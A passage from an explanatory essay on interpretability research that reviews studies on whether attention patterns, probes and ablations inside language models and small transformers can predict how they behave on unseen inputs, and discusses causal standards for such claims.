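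These are forecasts only in a limited sense. Counterfactual simulation has to run the model on the new prompt, so it evaluates an answer that already exists. Huang and colleagues also define a shift by whether it disturbs how the model does the task, because they can't inspect Llama's training data. Some of their altered prompts may therefore closely resemble that data. The method also assumes that the prompt determines the right answer, so it couldn't detect a concept shift, such as a city becoming part of a different country.

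The price task is a good test of Egan's idea because "it checks whether one number lies between two others" is a mathematical description that doesn't depend on currency. But the model's accuracy fell by five percentage points when the currency changed. The description was accurate for most runs, and looking inside the model helped identify the exceptions.

### Equal or nested?

A forecaster may also want to know which of two functions a network has learned before giving it any input that separates them. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied this with 270 small Transformers, networks of the same general type as a language model. Each had to classify strings of round brackets, up to 40 symbols long, as valid or invalid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string with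 n symbols. Two rules fit the training data:

- *equal count*: o(n) = c(n);
- *properly nested*: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in the wrong order. In "())(()", for example, the third symbol is a closing bracket with no opening bracket left to match. A network that follows the counting rule should accept this string, and one that follows the nesting rule should reject it.

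The networks had one, two or three layers and different training settings, and all of them classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. 66 networks accepted all 1,000 test strings, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90 percent of them. Many of the rest accepted some and rejected others.

Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences from the networks' *attention*. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens and gives each of them a weight. The researchers looked at the weights each head gave at the end of each string. A position violates the bracket order if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as they do only at the third symbol of "())(()". A head tracks violations if it gives every violating position more weight than every other position, or gives every violating position less. The researchers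 looked for heads that did this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. However, 32 percent of the networks that rejected most test strings had no such head, so the sign missed many of the nested networks. The researchers identified the heads using only familiar strings, so this is a forecast about new inputs.

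They also compared the sign in the heads with a forecast based only on a network's number of layers, number of heads and training settings. For networks whose settings were already represented in the fitting data, the settings forecast had an AUROC of 0.95 and the sign had 0.85. For an unseen combination of settings, the settings forecast fell to 0.54, close to guessing, and the sign fell to 0.73. So looking inside a network was most useful when it differed from the networks the researchers had already studied.

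A second experiment used 79 larger networks that turn statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" An attention pattern on familiar sentences again predicted which rule a network would follow, with an AUROC of 0.76.

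### Removing the pattern

The natural explanation is that the networks use these heads to apply the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the pattern (an *ablation*) by making every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier tokens, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

The effect depended on the type of head. Some heads consistently gave more weight to violations, and networks with these heads generally became worse at rejecting badly nested strings after the ablation. Other heads favored violations only if the last symbol was a violation, and otherwise favored the remaining positions. Networks with these *sign-matching* heads generally became better at rejecting badly nested strings, so the heads had generally been making the networks worse at applying the nesting rule, even though their attention pattern correlated with it. Removing one head at a time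 had similar but smaller effects. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads made almost no difference.

The bracket result is less striking because it depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. Ablating the two types had opposite effects when they sorted the heads by what they did on the new strings. When they sorted them by what they did on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings changed on the new ones and consistently favored violations. So the heads that predicted the rule were not exactly the same group as the heads that suppressed it. A head's description, like the name of a discovered feature, can fail on new data.

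The ablation also had very different effects on familiar and new strings. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the correlation between its effects on familiar and new strings was just 0.24. Seeing so little change on familiar strings could have led someone to badly underestimate how much a network's attention patterns mattered on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere.

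Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed a rule the researchers hadn't planned for, accepting test strings that began with an opening bracket and rejecting all others. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones and would have been right only about 75 percent of the time. All 18 were trained without *weight decay*, which continually shrinks weights and tends to remove mechanisms a network no longer needs. Other one-layer networks seem to have passed through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that these 18 networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't isolate the mechanism. If they're right, a network can pass every familiar test while retaining a suppressed rule that determines its behavior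 on new strings.

### Must a predictor be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict what it will do. Li and colleagues disagree, and compare their approach to studies linking red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Hair color can help a doctor predict someone's response to a drug, even though it doesn't affect that response, because the two tend to be inherited together.

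Their results are compatible because the two groups asked different questions. Huang and colleagues studied one model and asked which of its answers were wrong. An answer depends on what the model computes for that prompt, so it makes sense to look for signs of error in a variable that contributes to the answer. Li and colleagues studied many networks and asked which rule each had learned. Training can produce both a rule and an attention pattern that accompanies it, and the pattern is then a useful sign of the rule even if the network doesn't need the pattern.

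A sign can predict a behavior without causing it, but it is reliable only while the process that links the two stays the same. If patients start dyeing their hair, the doctor's forecasts will get worse. In the bracket networks, the sign became less accurate for unseen training settings, though it still did better than guessing. Li and colleagues also confirmed the link by testing a large population of networks on the new strings. A company with one very large model has no such population and may be unable to train one.

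Causing a model's behavior isn't enough to make a variable a good predictor of it either. Huang and colleagues found early-layer activations that strongly affected the model's answers but poorly predicted whether those answers were right. The model probably computes these early variables easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. Similarly, a car needs fuel to run, but a full tank is a poor predictor of whether it will start if most failures come from the battery.

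The distinction matters more for someone who wants to change a network. A developer who noticed that sign-matching heads were correlated with the nesting rule might strengthen those heads to make the rule more reliable, but the ablations suggest that this could make it less reliable.

Both experiments used labels that don't mention the environment. "Above the lower amount", "first or second name" and "properly nested" apply equally to any internal duplicate given the same input, wherever it is. These labels are close to the mathematical descriptions that Egan recommends, and they led to good forecasts. But in both cases the researchers knew the task in advance. Huang and colleagues started from descriptions that earlier researchers had already checked, and Li and colleagues designed their data around two known rules. Such preparation can miss other rules. A search for signs of counting or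 nesting wouldn't have revealed the third rule, used by 18 networks, of looking at the first symbol.

### Does a claim need causal support to generalize?

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Shruti Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, illustrated here with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

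| Level | Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | Whether changing them would change anything |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Whether this works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

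In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as being at a higher level than their evidence. The figure depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues present the mismatch as a problem of terminology more than of unreliable findings.

They also argue that the evidence must rule out competing explanations. A magnetized iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetized one, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart. Likewise, properties that always occur together in a network's data, such as a text's topic and its mood, can't be told apart from that data alone.

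Neel Nanda and others would judge methods by whether they succeed on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports predictions about other settings only if that success depends on something that also holds in those settings. With an explanation of why a method works, developers know which assumption to check before they rely on it in a new setting.

That is a good reason to look for causes, but the bracket experiment shows that a forecast can succeed without identifying a cause. It also shows that an intervention's effect on familiar data may be a poor guide to its effect elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues accept that an intervention supports a conclusion only under the conditions tested. Their argument is strongest for claims about how a network works or how to change it, and weaker for forecasts that researchers can check directly on new inputs.

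In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures. They point out that causal findings often fail these standards. For example, adding the same direction to a model's activations may have the intended effect on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behavior.

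Knowing what a feature causes doesn't settle what it responds to, either. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the system choose the masculine form, but the training data can't show whether that neuron detects doctors or men, just as the ally trials couldn't show whether Jayabahu's probe tracked the truth or the prescribed answer. If the neuron detects doctors, the system will tend to use the masculine form for a woman who is a doctor.

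Researchers are now trying to make such forecasts for much larger models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition based on olympiad-level mathematics, citing the price-tag and bracket experiments as related work. Entrants get a problem that a model has solved and must judge, partly from the model's internals, whether it would still solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with new side lengths. The organizers write out the steps of a valid solution for each problem, but nobody tells the entrants which steps the model actually follows.

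In the organizers' first trials, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time. Both figures came from a small sample and varied considerably between subsets of the data. Neither method is designed to identify the steps by which the model solves a problem.
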